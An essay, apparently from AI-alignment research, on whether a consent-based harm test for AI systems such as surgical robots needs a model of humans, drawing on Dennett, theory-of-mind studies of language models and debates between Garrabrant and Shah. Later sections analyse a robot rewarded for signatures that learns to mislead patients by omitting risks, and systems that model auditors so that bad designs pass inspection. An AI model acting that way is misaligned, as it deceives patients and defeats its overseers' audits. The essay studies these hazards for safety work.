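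This ignorance can lead to serious mistakes. Suppose a surgical robot scores 1 for doing what the patient wants and −1 for doing the opposite. If it operates on an unwilling patient or turns away a willing one, it falls 2 short of the best score. If it decides by tossing a coin, it falls 1 short on average, whatever the patient wants. That is half the worst possible shortfall, and a robot with no information about what the patient wants can't guarantee a smaller average. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a general theorem that gives the same result.

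When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and they find that this preference makes the problem worse by favouring the absurd pairs. A program that already describes the patient's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of them. A pair that people would find reasonable must also describe her biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she would pay for chocolate and why it shifts the price of wine less.

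The claim that reasonable pairs are more complex is a conjecture, which the paper supports mostly with qualitative arguments. There is a proof of the related result that reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the length of the program, at least in any ordinary programming language. So a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what a patient wants from its opposite.

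A brain scan would provide evidence that behaviour does not. If it showed the patient comparing outcomes before she picked up the pen, it would count heavily against the theory that she would sign regardless of the rewards. The reversed pair is harder to exclude. Suppose activity in some circuit is always highest for the option she goes on to choose. That activity might reflect how much she wants each option, if she picks what she wants most, or how much she dislikes each option, if she picks what she dislikes most. The second theory is absurd, but that judgment assumes people mostly pursue what they want.

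Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as wanting something or being rational, which we cannot learn from observation alone. With access to the brain, we would probably need fewer of these assumptions, but still some. A frightened patient who resolves to go ahead with an operation has one brain process that inclines her towards it and another that inclines her against it. A complete scan would record both without showing which represents her decision.

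The result matters less if consent consists of words or signs, because a camera can record a patient's signature without anyone having to work out what she wants. It matters again if the test for consent includes whether she signed out of fear.

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They hope that a small set of these assumptions, combined with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest. The machine would still need a modest amount of information about human values to start with.

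### Whether harm can be specified at all

Young presents the incompleteness of any harm specification as a theorem of information theory. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I the information in a system's specifications. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the right classification is before one consults the specifications. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty they remove. The theorem states that

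I(O; I) < H(O),

so some uncertainty always remains. The sketched proof is that harm is external to the system and must therefore contain information that the system lacks.

That step does not follow, since a photocopy is external to the original and can still contain every word of it. Supervenience also provides a counterexample. If p is a complete physical history and each such history determines one verdict, then p leaves no uncertainty about harm, so I(O; p) = H(O). The inequality holds for specifications that omit something relevant. Every practical specification probably does, but that is a weaker and less surprising claim.

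Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values indicating a better-aligned system. But mutual information measures only whether someone could recover the right answers. A specification that swapped the labels "harmful" and "harmless" for every act would still have a perfect ratio of 1, because swapping them back would correct it. The ratio therefore does not address the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identify, which is how to tell the right answers from their opposites.

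The paper is more useful on ambiguity. Young represents a concept as a set of possible meanings with a probability for each, and calls the entropy of that distribution semantic entropy. If half of speakers used "consent" for a state of mind and the other half for an outward sign, its semantic entropy would be −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit. More data about the patients would not reduce this, because the speakers disagree about what the word means. Young's further claim, that no finite learning process can fully capture an ambiguous concept, is a conjecture. Even so, a system that gives a single verdict on a shy but willing patient has to adopt some speakers' meaning over others'.

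### Consent in language models

Language models have learned much about how people use the word "consent", including some of the odd ways they use it. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tested eight models on consent obtained by lies. An essential lie concerns the nature of what someone agrees to, while a material lie concerns something else that matters to the decision. A nurse who says she is injecting salt water but uses an equally harmless sugar solution tells an essential lie, though it may not matter much to the patient. A surgeon who claims experience he doesn't have tells a material lie that may matter a great deal.

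Seven of the eight models rated consent higher after material lies than after essential ones, even though seven rated the material lies as more important to the victim. According to the study, this conflicts with legal doctrine but matches the pattern in people's judgements. Without the persona instructions in the prompt, seven models still rated consent higher after material lies, and all eight rated those lies as more important.

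The study's statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Its p-value of .035 is the probability (9/256) that at least seven of the eight models would go in the predicted direction if each were equally likely to go either way. A test for an effect in either direction would double this to .07. The calculation also treats the models as independent, although developers train them on much of the same text.

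Even a perfect match with ordinary speakers would not make the models reliable judges of valid consent. A harm test that adopted these ratings would be most lenient about the lies that victims mind most. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) also varied consent in the stories it gave to models, running each prompt ten times. It aimed to measure bias in how models assess victims, so it gives little evidence of whether models can tell when somebody has consented.

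Philosophers have also used much smaller networks in the dispute over patterns. Jonathan Dancy, who denies that morality depends on principles, suggested that neural networks might show how people classify cases without them. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* casts doubt on this with simple networks that sort moral cases. Any trained network applies a finite procedure to its inputs, even if nobody can state that procedure, and this favours Jackson, Pettit and Smith. But when a network learns from labelled cases, the labels come from people who already have the concept.

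Language models depend on such people too. Their training text is full of accusations, apologies, court judgments and advice about consent, in which writers say what they mind and why. Unlike the information available to Roberts's outsider, this text has included evaluations from the start. To test whether consent can be found without evaluations, researchers would have to train a system on records of events that contained no human commentary. Such records would be hard to obtain, because a recording of people giving and refusing consent includes them saying what they want.

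## When a detailed world-model is a model of humans

A world-model can distinguish the operation in *Mohr v. Williams* from a consensual one only if it represents what people think and say, which makes it a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's broad sense. Designers who want a safety test without human models therefore seem to face a dilemma.

1. If a world-model is coarse, a test based on it cannot distinguish consensual acts from nonconsensual ones.
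2. If a world-model is fine enough to register consent, it is a human model.
3. So a test that takes account of consent needs a human model.

The first premise is roughly right, but it assumes that a world-model is equally detailed throughout. A hospital system could model everything in little detail except whether a patient had signed a form. It would detect a surgeon operating without a signature, but not one who got the signature by lying. A test has to represent more about people to detect more kinds of invalid consent.

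The second premise is harder to assess because a system can hold facts about a person in very different ways, and it isn't obvious that all of them count as modelling her.

### A scan, a simulation and a description

Suppose a hospital computer stores a complete physical record of a patient's brain at the moment she picks up the pen. If consent is purely a state of mind, the record may be enough to determine whether she consents. But a computer that can only store and copy the record cannot compute the answer.

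A more powerful computer could apply the laws of physics to the same record and predict what the patient's brain and body will do next, including the path of her hand and the shape of the ink on the page. Another computer might have no information about her neurons and represent only that she believes the surgeon will remove a tumour and that she wants him to. This description leaves out nearly everything in the scan, but it comes much closer to describing her agreement.

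*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes physical world models from "mental world models", which represent users' beliefs, goals and preferences, and recommends the latter for systems that work with people. This distinction would be unnecessary if a good enough physical model automatically provided the mental one.

### The physicists from Mars

A thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett helps to show whether it does. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes several strategies for prediction. Someone who takes the physical stance works from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects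 it to act accordingly. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts really has beliefs.

Robert Nozick objected by imagining Martians so clever that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street and predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average. They never need to think of anyone as believing or wanting anything. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* describes the worry that a person would then be a believer relative to us but not relative to the Martians.

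Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. He or someone else could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern, even though all their predictions are correct.

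The same goes for a patient who says yes to an operation. The Martians can predict the sound of her voice and everything the surgeon does afterwards. But unless they also see that a nod or a signature would have served the same purpose, they have no category that covers all three. They could perfectly predict a thousand operations, some consensual and some not, without ever sorting them by consent. A simulation therefore doesn't describe the patient as believing and wanting, and a stored scan falls even further short.

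Dennett argues that his Martians, who are perfect predictors, could not lack the concepts of belief and desire altogether. They might fail to apply the concepts to us, but beings who observe, theorise and communicate must regard themselves and each other as having beliefs. He points out that a Martian who bets with an Earthling already treats his opponent as someone who wants to win. This argument does not obviously extend to every AI system. A program that only simulates particles doesn't theorise or talk to anyone, so it could lack the concepts. It is much harder to see how a surgical robot that discusses risks with patients could lack them.

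Two early responses to Dennett help to explain why more physical detail is not enough. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) argues that intentional concepts are meaningful only in approximate theories. If so, a designer who keeps adding detail to a physical description may make consent harder to identify, because it is easier to see in a coarser description. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that such concepts are legitimate only when they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. This suggests testing a system trained to recognise agreement from nods on other signs of agreement, such as signatures and rolled-up sleeves. If it recognises those too, it has probably learned something about agreement and not only about head movements.

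A designer with a simulation could use it to judge whether an act was consensual without programming in any concept of consent. The simplest way would be to have a simulated nurse ask the simulated patient whether she agreed. The program would only need to recognise the word "yes", because the simulated patient would supply the concept herself. But this is clearly a model of humans, since it consults a copy of a human mind.

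The Martians' method is also far beyond any real machine. In another of Dennett's examples, a woman's husband phones to say he will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. An Earthling who overhears her side of the call predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. A system with limited computing power would do much better to represent what the husband wants. So although physical prediction doesn't logically require a description in terms of belief and desire, there is a strong reason for such a system to acquire one if it has to predict people.

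### Four criteria for a human model

Whether the second premise is true depends on what makes something a human model. One criterion is how much information a system shares with human preferences. Let M be everything a system stores about a patient and P be what she wants. The amount they share is the mutual information I(M; P), the measure that Young applied to harm specifications. If g is any way of summarising M, then

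I(g(M); P) ≤ I(M; P),

because processing data cannot add information about its source. By this criterion a complete brain scan is at least as much of a human model as any description computed from it, even if it sits unread on a disk.

Now consider a system whose only job is to detect whether a patient agreed to an operation. Suppose that half of patients agree, that 90% of those who agree want the operation, and that 10% of those who don't agree want it anyway. Before the system reports, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given patient wants the operation. Once an accurate detector has reported, the remaining uncertainty is

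−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The detector's report therefore shares about 0.53 bits of information with her preferences. The figure would be zero only if people who agreed to the operation were no more likely to want it than people who didn't. So if sharing any information with people's preferences makes something a model of humans, every accurate consent detector is one, and so is a road map, which carries some information about where people like to go. A usable version of the criterion needs a threshold, which information theory doesn't provide.

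A second criterion is the ability to predict human reactions. A detector that reports only "agreed" or "did not agree" might help someone guess which patients will complain, but not what they will say or what would change their minds. This criterion, too, is a matter of degree. An unread brain scan predicts no reactions, a simulation predicts all of them, and any robot that operates on conscious patients has to predict at least that they may flinch.

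One might instead reserve the term for computations that reproduce a mind. This is the narrowest criterion, and it depends on the unsettled philosophical question of whether a simulated brain would think and feel. A detector with a single yes-or-no output clearly doesn't reproduce a patient's mind, whatever the answer.

The remaining criterion is whether a system was trained on human data. This depends on how the system was made, so two systems that work identically can differ on it. If engineers wrote a program by hand and a learning algorithm produced exactly the same program from recordings of patients, only the second would count as a human model by this criterion.

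The verdict on a consent detector therefore depends on its design as well as on the criterion. The table compares a program that checks a form for a signature, a network trained on human-labelled recordings of consultations, and a simulation in which a nurse questions the patient.

| Type of detector | Shares information with preferences | Predicts reactions | Reproduces a mind | Trained on human data |
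|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Yes | Barely | No | No |
| Network trained on consultations | Yes | To some extent | No | Yes |
| Simulated patient | Yes, more than the others | Yes | Possibly | Only if her brain scan counts as training data |

The second premise holds for every row if shared information is enough to count as a human model. But if a human model has to reproduce a mind, the premise fails for the detectors engineers are likely to build. Under the other two criteria, whether it holds depends on the design. The dilemma therefore cannot show that a system sensitive to consent must have a human model in whatever sense the designer was trying to avoid.

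### The behaviorist genie

Designers could also allow a system some models of people and forbid others. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, describes such a system. A "genie" here is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks set by its user. A behaviorist genie must not model minds in more detail than a whitelisted class of models permits. The hope is that it could still understand material objects and technology extremely well.

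The entry outlines two kinds of design. In one, the system monitors its own reasoning and, when a problem might become one about minds, hands it to a set of permitted models. In the other, the system runs on known algorithms and cannot improve itself, and its designers deliberately give it little ability to model people.

Both are demanding. The permitted models of humans must clearly not be sapient, and the designers need a reliable way to detect every time the system tries to model a human. Arbital also discusses a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test would have to have no loopholes but still pass enough harmless computations for the system to do its work.

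A simple consent detector would easily fit inside a whitelisted class. It might keep three yes-or-no entries for each patient: whether someone explained the risks, whether she then said yes, and whether she has since said no. Such a model has only eight possible states and is clearly not a person. But it would classify a patient as consenting even if her surgeon had lied about his experience.

To detect the lie, the model needs entries for whether the surgeon has performed the operation, whether he believes he has, and whether the patient believes he has. Under Dougherty's argument about accountability, each party must know what the other believes, so the model would need two more entries for what each thinks the other believes. If every belief is a yes or no, that makes five entries for one fact and 50 for ten, which is still a small table and does not reproduce anyone's mind.

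So sapience is not the obstacle to whitelisting a consent detector. It is harder to decide which facts the table should include, because philosophers disagree about which lies invalidate consent. A designer who wants to prevent manipulation might also reject the table because a list of a patient's false beliefs would help anyone who wanted to deceive her.

Monitoring would be even harder. According to Arbital, the system must recognise when it is modelling something that humans only partly affect. In a hospital, that includes almost everything, from appointment times and drug orders to the position of a trolley in the corridor. In a version of the design where human monitors approve each new subject of human modelling, a system that started one every second would need 86,400 approvals a day.

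A commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would give up that much usefulness for safety. The commenter adds that if designers could control an AI system until it started thinking about people, something would be deeply wrong with the system anyway. The point about usefulness is less persuasive for a surgical robot, which works mostly on tissue, than for the general-purpose system described in the entry.

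### Belief as a by-product of prediction

A monitor that looks for attempts to model humans may also find none, because a system can come to represent someone's beliefs simply by learning to predict what happens next. In an early demonstration, Rabinowitz and colleagues (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of artificial agents in small grid mazes. Each agent had to reach a star and then collect its preferred object, but it could see only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it. When it reached the star, there was a 10% chance that the other objects would instantly swap places. If this happened out of view, the agent headed for where its object used to be.

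ToMnet received the whole maze as input, including swaps that the agent could not see. It still predicted that an agent would carry on as before when a swap happened far away from it. The researchers tested it on 40 agents that were not in its training data. ToMnet made similar predictions even when its training had included no swaps. However, it did not learn a sharp limit to what agents could see, and it somewhat overestimated how much distant changes would affect them.

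Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an implicit grasp of false belief can arise just from observing competent agents. ToMnet may instead have learned only that distant objects rarely affect an agent's next move, a simpler rule that fits its predictions fairly well. In another experiment, however, it inferred from past behaviour how far different agents could see. It could output an agent's beliefs only after the researchers trained it on the agents' own reports of their beliefs, a method they did not expect to scale to the real world.

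ToMnet also learned to represent preferences. In a simpler experiment, it had to compress what it had learned about each agent into two numbers. The researchers had not trained it to infer what the agents wanted, but when they plotted the numbers, agents with the same favourite object clustered together. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, because the researchers had built the agents to pursue rewards competently and so already knew how to interpret the clusters.

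A predictor usually does better by tracking hidden factors that affect what comes next, which is a general reason to expect such by-products. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested this with 40 hidden Markov models, which are random processes that produce symbols according to an unobserved internal state. The researchers gave existing language models long sequences of these symbols. They then looked for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state, using linear probes, which are simple statistical tools for estimating a quantity from a network's internal activity.

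The probes recovered these probabilities, including information not needed to predict the next symbol, and recovered more of that information in the processes where theory predicted more. The "belief" in the title is the predictor's own estimate of a hidden state, not a belief attributed to a person, but a patient's willingness is also a hidden state.

### What language models have learned about belief

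Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) probed models on stories in which a character misses an event that the reader knows about. In a typical story of this kind, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probes could separately decode the character's belief and the reader's knowledge in two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The representations were generally stronger for what the reader knew.

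Critics have asked whether success on such stories shows anything more than familiarity with a famous test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a challenge from Ullman in 2023. In the standard version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made small changes that removed the false belief, and GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust its answer. The debate continues, but the models have changed since then. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found nearly perfect scores on a set of stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings, though it notes that models may still use shortcuts on the classic false-belief test because it is so famous.

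Small models look less capable in a larger comparison. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models with public weights on 192 passages in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, with or without the first character present. Only 14 models (34%) responded reliably to whether the first character knew about the move. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with about 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. Both people and models attributed false beliefs more readily when a passage used the word "thinks" than when it described where the character looked, so some of the effect may come from how people use words.

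Experiments that intervene inside a model offer better evidence than test scores or probes, since a probe can find information that the model never uses. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used short stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model has to complete the sentence "Carol thinks the cup is". They varied the order of events to rule out simple shortcuts, such as repeating the last colour. Three models with about 3 billion parameters could not complete the sentence reliably, and three with about 7 billion could. Changing which painter Carol had seen changed the answer in 99% of cases for one 7-billion-parameter model and 99.5% for another.

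They then copied small parts of a model's internal activity from one story to another. One part held the colour, and changing it affected answers about a character's belief and answers about the real cup almost equally. Separate activity, at the point of the question, selected whether the model would answer about belief or about reality. In a model called OLMo-2-7B, removing the component that selected belief reduced the rate of correct answers about belief from 95.6% to zero. Removing the component that selected reality had almost no effect on those answers.

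This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to build a behaviorist genie, since it suggests that designers could find and remove a model's representation of belief without removing its knowledge of the facts. But the stories were about the colours of cups, and Steele and colleagues did not test whether the models could predict what a character would do. A model that can no longer answer questions about belief might still predict behaviour in some other way. Steele and colleagues also take no position on whether such a mechanism gives a model beliefs of its own.

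*Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system for discovering how neural networks work. In a small language model called Pythia-1B, the system found "belief heads", components that the model uses to handle beliefs, and confirmed their role by disabling them. The heads formed during ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns only to predict text, and the model's ability to handle beliefs changed as the heads developed. The system found similar heads in another family of models.

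Language models can therefore represent beliefs without explicit instructions to do so. But they all learned from human writing, so if training data is the criterion, they were models of humans from the start. ToMnet learned without language, which makes it closer to a system trained only on physical events, but it observed artificial agents in a grid world.

### Video models and the empty box

Models that learn from video seem like a better test, since they learn largely from how things look and move. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that probes could decode a character's beliefs from LLaVA-Next-Video, which takes video as input, while it processed scenes in a simple two-dimensional grid. But LLaVA-Next-Video includes a language model, so it may have learned to represent beliefs from text.

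Models that generate video do worse. *MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 of them an image and a description of what a person in it perceived, believed or wanted, without saying what the person would do. For example, if a man wrongly believes that a box contains something, the video should show him opening it. Across 744 prompts, the models scored between 3.8 and 4.6 out of 5 for physical and everyday plausibility, but the person did what the described mental state implied in only 11.9% to 59.5% of the videos, depending on the model.

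The benchmark also paired prompts that used the same image with different mental states. The best model, Veo 3.1, got both videos right in 54.2% of pairs. Another AI model scored the videos, and its judgments of whether the action fitted the mental state matched those of human experts for 92% of a sample of 100 videos. A low score does not prove that a model has no representation of belief, because some videos showed no relevant action. The prompts stated what the person believed, so the benchmark did not test whether the models could work it out from a scene.

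These models may be too coarse even for some purely physical differences. *The Flip Test* (2026) reports that video world models fail to learn the state of the world in scenes where a few millimetres decide the outcome, such as whether a cup near the edge of a table will fall. When the models represent people, Li and colleagues find a recurring error they call "omniscient bias", in which characters act on the true state of the scene instead of on what they believe. If a surgeon has lied to a patient about his experience, a surgical robot that planned with such a model might predict that she will act on the truth, and so mistake her yes for informed consent.

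## Whether modelling humans defeats the purpose

Suppose a surgical robot can register consent only if it has some model of the people around it. How much this matters depends on why its designers wanted a value-neutral criterion. One aim is to take no side on what people ought to value, and another is to avoid needing a model of humans. Designers can achieve either aim without the other.

### Neutral descriptions and flat bans

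A hospital computer might report that a patient wants her tumour removed, is afraid of the anaesthetic and would refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons. The report contains no judgement about whether she is right to refuse blood or whether anyone should respect her refusal. But the computer would need a fairly detailed model of her to produce the report.

A rule that a robot must never cut human skin is the opposite case. The robot has to recognise skin, but it doesn't have to represent anything that people think or do. Yet the rule implies that unbroken skin matters more than anything surgery could achieve, a value judgement most cancer patients would reject. The rule also contains a little information about whoever wrote it. Kumar and Garrabrant discuss this kind of information under the heading of implicit human models, and point out that even an abstract puzzle carries some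 information about its designer.

The computer's neutral report becomes part of a harm test only when somebody adds a rule, such as "do not operate on a patient who refuses". This rule favours people's own decisions about their bodies over the view that saving life always comes first. Any harm test involves a value judgement, because calling an act harmful counts against it. A consent test can still be even-handed between patients. If one refuses blood and another accepts it, the designer doesn't have to decide whose religion is better.

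### Hubinger's value-neutrality

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses "value-neutral" in a different sense in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019). He hopes to divide an AI model into an objective, which determines what the model pursues, and an optimisation procedure, which determines how. The procedure is value-neutral if it serves many objectives equally well, so that if people with different goals each had a copy, none would gain an advantage over the others.

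Hubinger adapts the mathematics of attainable utility preservation, the penalty on changes in what a system could still achieve. Let Gᵢ be the amount by which procedure f improves on doing nothing when it serves objective i. His measure is then

N(f) = standard deviation of G₁, G₂, ..., Gₙ,

and a perfectly neutral procedure scores zero. Suppose one procedure improves three objectives by 5 each, and another improves them by 9, 5 and 1. The changes add up to 15 in both cases, so a penalty on total change would treat the procedures alike. Hubinger's measure gives 0 for the even procedure and about 3.3 for the uneven one. It keeps the signs of the changes, because a procedure that helped one goal by 5 and set another back by 5 would hardly be neutral.

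One commenter pointed out that a system can make more paperclips but cannot make perpetual motion machines, so if the objectives include both, even a procedure most people would call neutral will get a high score.

Neutrality in this sense cannot distinguish surgery from battery, because a planning procedure that served a careful surgeon and an attacker equally well would be neutral between them. Hubinger worries that AI might be better at pursuing goals that are easy to specify than at pursuing others that people care about. For example, a hospital's system might be very good at shortening operations but poor at making sure that patients understand them.

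### Audits and reversed signs

The case for keeping human models out of AI systems rests on particular hazards. Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind artificial general intelligence, which could work across many domains and might know a great deal about people. A detector that reports only whether a patient agreed is much narrower, and not all of the hazards apply to it.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that modelling humans makes audits less independent. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows about trains and roads but nothing about the inspectors, a design that looks good to them is probably good. If the system also models what people approve of, they argue, looking good is weaker evidence that the design is good.

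Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of candidate designs are good, that all the good ones look good, and that 5% of the bad ones also look good. The probability that a good-looking design is good is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 69%. If modelling the inspectors raises the share of bad designs that look good from 5% to 60%, that probability falls to about 16%.

A consent detector has a version of this problem if engineers train it on recordings labelled by nurses and then ask the same nurses to check its results. If the nurses believed a surgeon's lies, the detector will reproduce their mistake and they won't notice. Auditors can avoid this by using other evidence, such as the surgeon's employment record or later interviews with patients. The problem is worse if engineers reward a robot whenever the detector registers agreement, because the robot then has an incentive to produce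 whatever the detector misclassifies as agreement.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that making audits less independent increases the risk, but he thought this mattered far less than choosing a good way to train the system. He also noted that a system whose behaviour passes an audit for human preferences must already have some information about those preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug could make a system pursue the wrong values. A bug that reverses the sign of an objective makes the system pursue the opposite of what its designers intended, which is worse when the objective concerns human preferences than when it concerns puzzles. OpenAI had such an accident while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. The company had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks. A bug reversed both the reward and a penalty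 that kept the text natural, and while the researchers slept, the model learned to produce only explicit text, in fluent language.

Even the simplest consent detector, which gives a robot one bit of information about each patient, carries this risk. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have agreed to surgery and the robot has time for 50 operations. If it chooses patients at random, it will operate on 25 unwilling people on average. With a working detector it will operate on none, but with a reversed detector all 50 of its patients will be unwilling, twice as many as with random selection.

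Such a gross error should be easy to find by testing the detector on a few patients whose answers the staff already know. Shah was not persuaded by this hazard because he thought it would be very serious only for a general-purpose optimiser with a fixed goal that nobody could correct. A hospital can switch off a faulty detector, though perhaps only after the first operation.

### Manipulation and threats

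Manipulation usually takes more knowledge. A system with a good psychological model of people can work out what mistakes they are likely to make and how they would respond to different behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant describe systems that model humans and systems that manipulate them as "very close" in the space of possible designs, so a small error might turn one into the other.

One commenter thought this sounded like magical thinking when applied to simple models. Suppose a police data scientist fits a statistical formula to old cases to predict which crimes detectives will solve. Nobody would stop the project for fear that the formula was too close to a machine for committing the perfect crime. A program that checks forms for signatures seems equally harmless, since it contains no information about what would frighten or flatter a patient.

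A robot can learn to manipulate patients even if its detector contains almost no information about them. Suppose the robot is rewarded for signatures and tries two explanations of the same operation. If it lists every risk, 60 out of 100 patients sign, but if it leaves out the worst one, 75 do. A robot that keeps whichever wording gets more signatures will start to mislead patients without representing their fears. The designer could prevent this by not rewarding signatures, which would do more good than making the detector cruder.

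Whether threats can sway an AI system depends on what it tries to achieve. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that if a system cares about satisfying human values, outsiders may threaten those values to make it do what they want. For example, an extortionist could tell a hospital's AI that he will operate on three people against their will unless it gives him drugs. An AI that aimed to minimise nonconsensual operations everywhere might hand over the drugs, but one that only refrained from performing such operations itself would have no reason to, even if its consent detector were extremely detailed.

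Shah saw this hazard as a downside of success, because a system that shares people's values is vulnerable to threats against what they value, and a system that doesn't share those values is worse. Another commenter observed that any agent with goals is open to threats, so the problem can arise without a bug. A consent detector mostly avoids the problem because it has no goals of its own.

### Simulated people

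The remaining hazards arise when a model of people becomes too much like a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of morally significant beings inside a computer "mind crime". Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models humans is more likely to create such beings, because its models may share whatever makes humans matter morally.

A table of yes-or-no entries about explanations and refusals carries no risk of creating someone who can suffer, and a network trained to classify consultations probably carries little. The risk is greater with a simulated patient whom a simulated nurse questions about an operation. If the patient can feel fear, running the consultation a thousand times may frighten her a thousand times. She would presumably have a claim to be asked first, and a designer who ran another simulation to find out whether she would agree would need consent for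 that one too.

Kumar and Garrabrant also discuss unexpected agents, which are parts of a system that develop their own goals. People pursue goals, so a system searching for a good way to predict them may settle on a component that also pursues goals, perhaps the wrong ones. They think human modelling increases this risk only slightly. The risk from a consent detector would again depend on its design, since a simulated patient is meant to have goals and a signature checker doesn't need any.

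### Avoiding hazards or avoiding humans

These differences support a reply from the discussion of the 2019 post. One commenter doubted that anyone could avoid modelling humans, at least implicitly, because practically every way of dividing up the world reflects human concerns. The commenter thought quantum field theory might be the only exception, but wasn't sure. Another answered that the purpose was to avoid particular hazards, and that a notion of "human-independent" that allowed only fundamental physics was wrong for that purpose.

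That seems right, and it means a designer can accept a signature checker without giving up what made avoiding human models attractive. But the first commenter also pointed out that if designers push hard to reduce human modelling, a competitive system may keep doing some of it implicitly, in ways that are harder to understand. For instance, a hospital robot that cannot represent refusals might learn that operations booked after two cancelled appointments tend to end in complaints. It would hold some information about unwilling patients under a label that no inspector would think to check.

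### How much a useful system must know

Shah's main objection is that useful systems will model people anyway. He treats choosing what a system should do as a matter of information. If a system could behave in 1,024 ways and people want exactly one of them, picking it out takes 10 bits, because each bit halves the number of candidates and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Real systems have far more options and so need more bits. A preference for low impact, other things being equal, supplies relatively few of them, and a designer who relies on it alone may get a system that never does anything.

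Shah argues that the most useful AI systems will obtain the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. Such systems, he says, will understand people well enough to model them, and so will bring back all the hazards of modelling humans. He says that impact measures, confinement and similar methods seem to avoid human models only because their proponents argue for their safety without addressing their usefulness.

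Shah's argument moves too quickly from information about people to hazards. A hospital's operating schedule contains thousands of bits about what patients and staff want, but loading it into a robot would not teach the robot how to frighten anyone. However, a schedule covers only what somebody foresaw. A robot that must handle surprises on its own has to work out what people would want, which takes something closer to a psychological model. The argument is therefore stronger for general-purpose systems than for narrow ones.

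If he is right about surgical robots, adding a consent detector requires little extra modelling of humans, because the robot already models its patients for other reasons. The detector would add the most to a system that otherwise modelled nothing about people, such as one that only proves theorems, but such a system would have little reason to ask for anyone's consent.

Besides the bucket of water, Armstrong gives another example of why even a low-impact system needs some human preferences. He imagines an AI with four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, a red and a blue light, and the AI's makers cannot remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. One possible utility function assigns an astronomically large loss to any yellow light in the room, which makes the war the low-impact option, even though it seems like the high-impact one. To dismiss such functions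 as silly, the designer has to use some information about what people care about.

As with the bucket, he thinks the designer needs only widely shared preferences, such as that a robot should avoid smashing vases but may disturb the air currents in the room. One commenter replied that even these preferences might not need a formal definition, because a system that divides the world up sensibly would probably never consider the yellow-light function. The commenter was willing to accept informal reasons for confidence, without a guarantee that the chance of failure is below one in a billion.

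People with very different moral views also agree on some cases of consent. They would condemn operating on a competent adult who has clearly refused and whose refusal endangers nobody else. A designer could build that judgement into a test without deciding what to do about shy patients, or about the woman with dementia who accepts the feeding tube she once refused. The test would use some human values, and it would give no answer or a wrong one where people disagree.

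### Garrabrant and Shah in 2021

In February 2021 Garrabrant and Shah discussed whether the field should put more work into systems that do little human modelling. By then Garrabrant's main reason for wanting this was one the 2019 post had not given. He thought overseers would find it very hard to tell safe reasoning about people from dangerous reasoning about them. They might have a better chance of checking that a system was thinking only about transistors or scanning technology, and of stopping it if it began to think about people.

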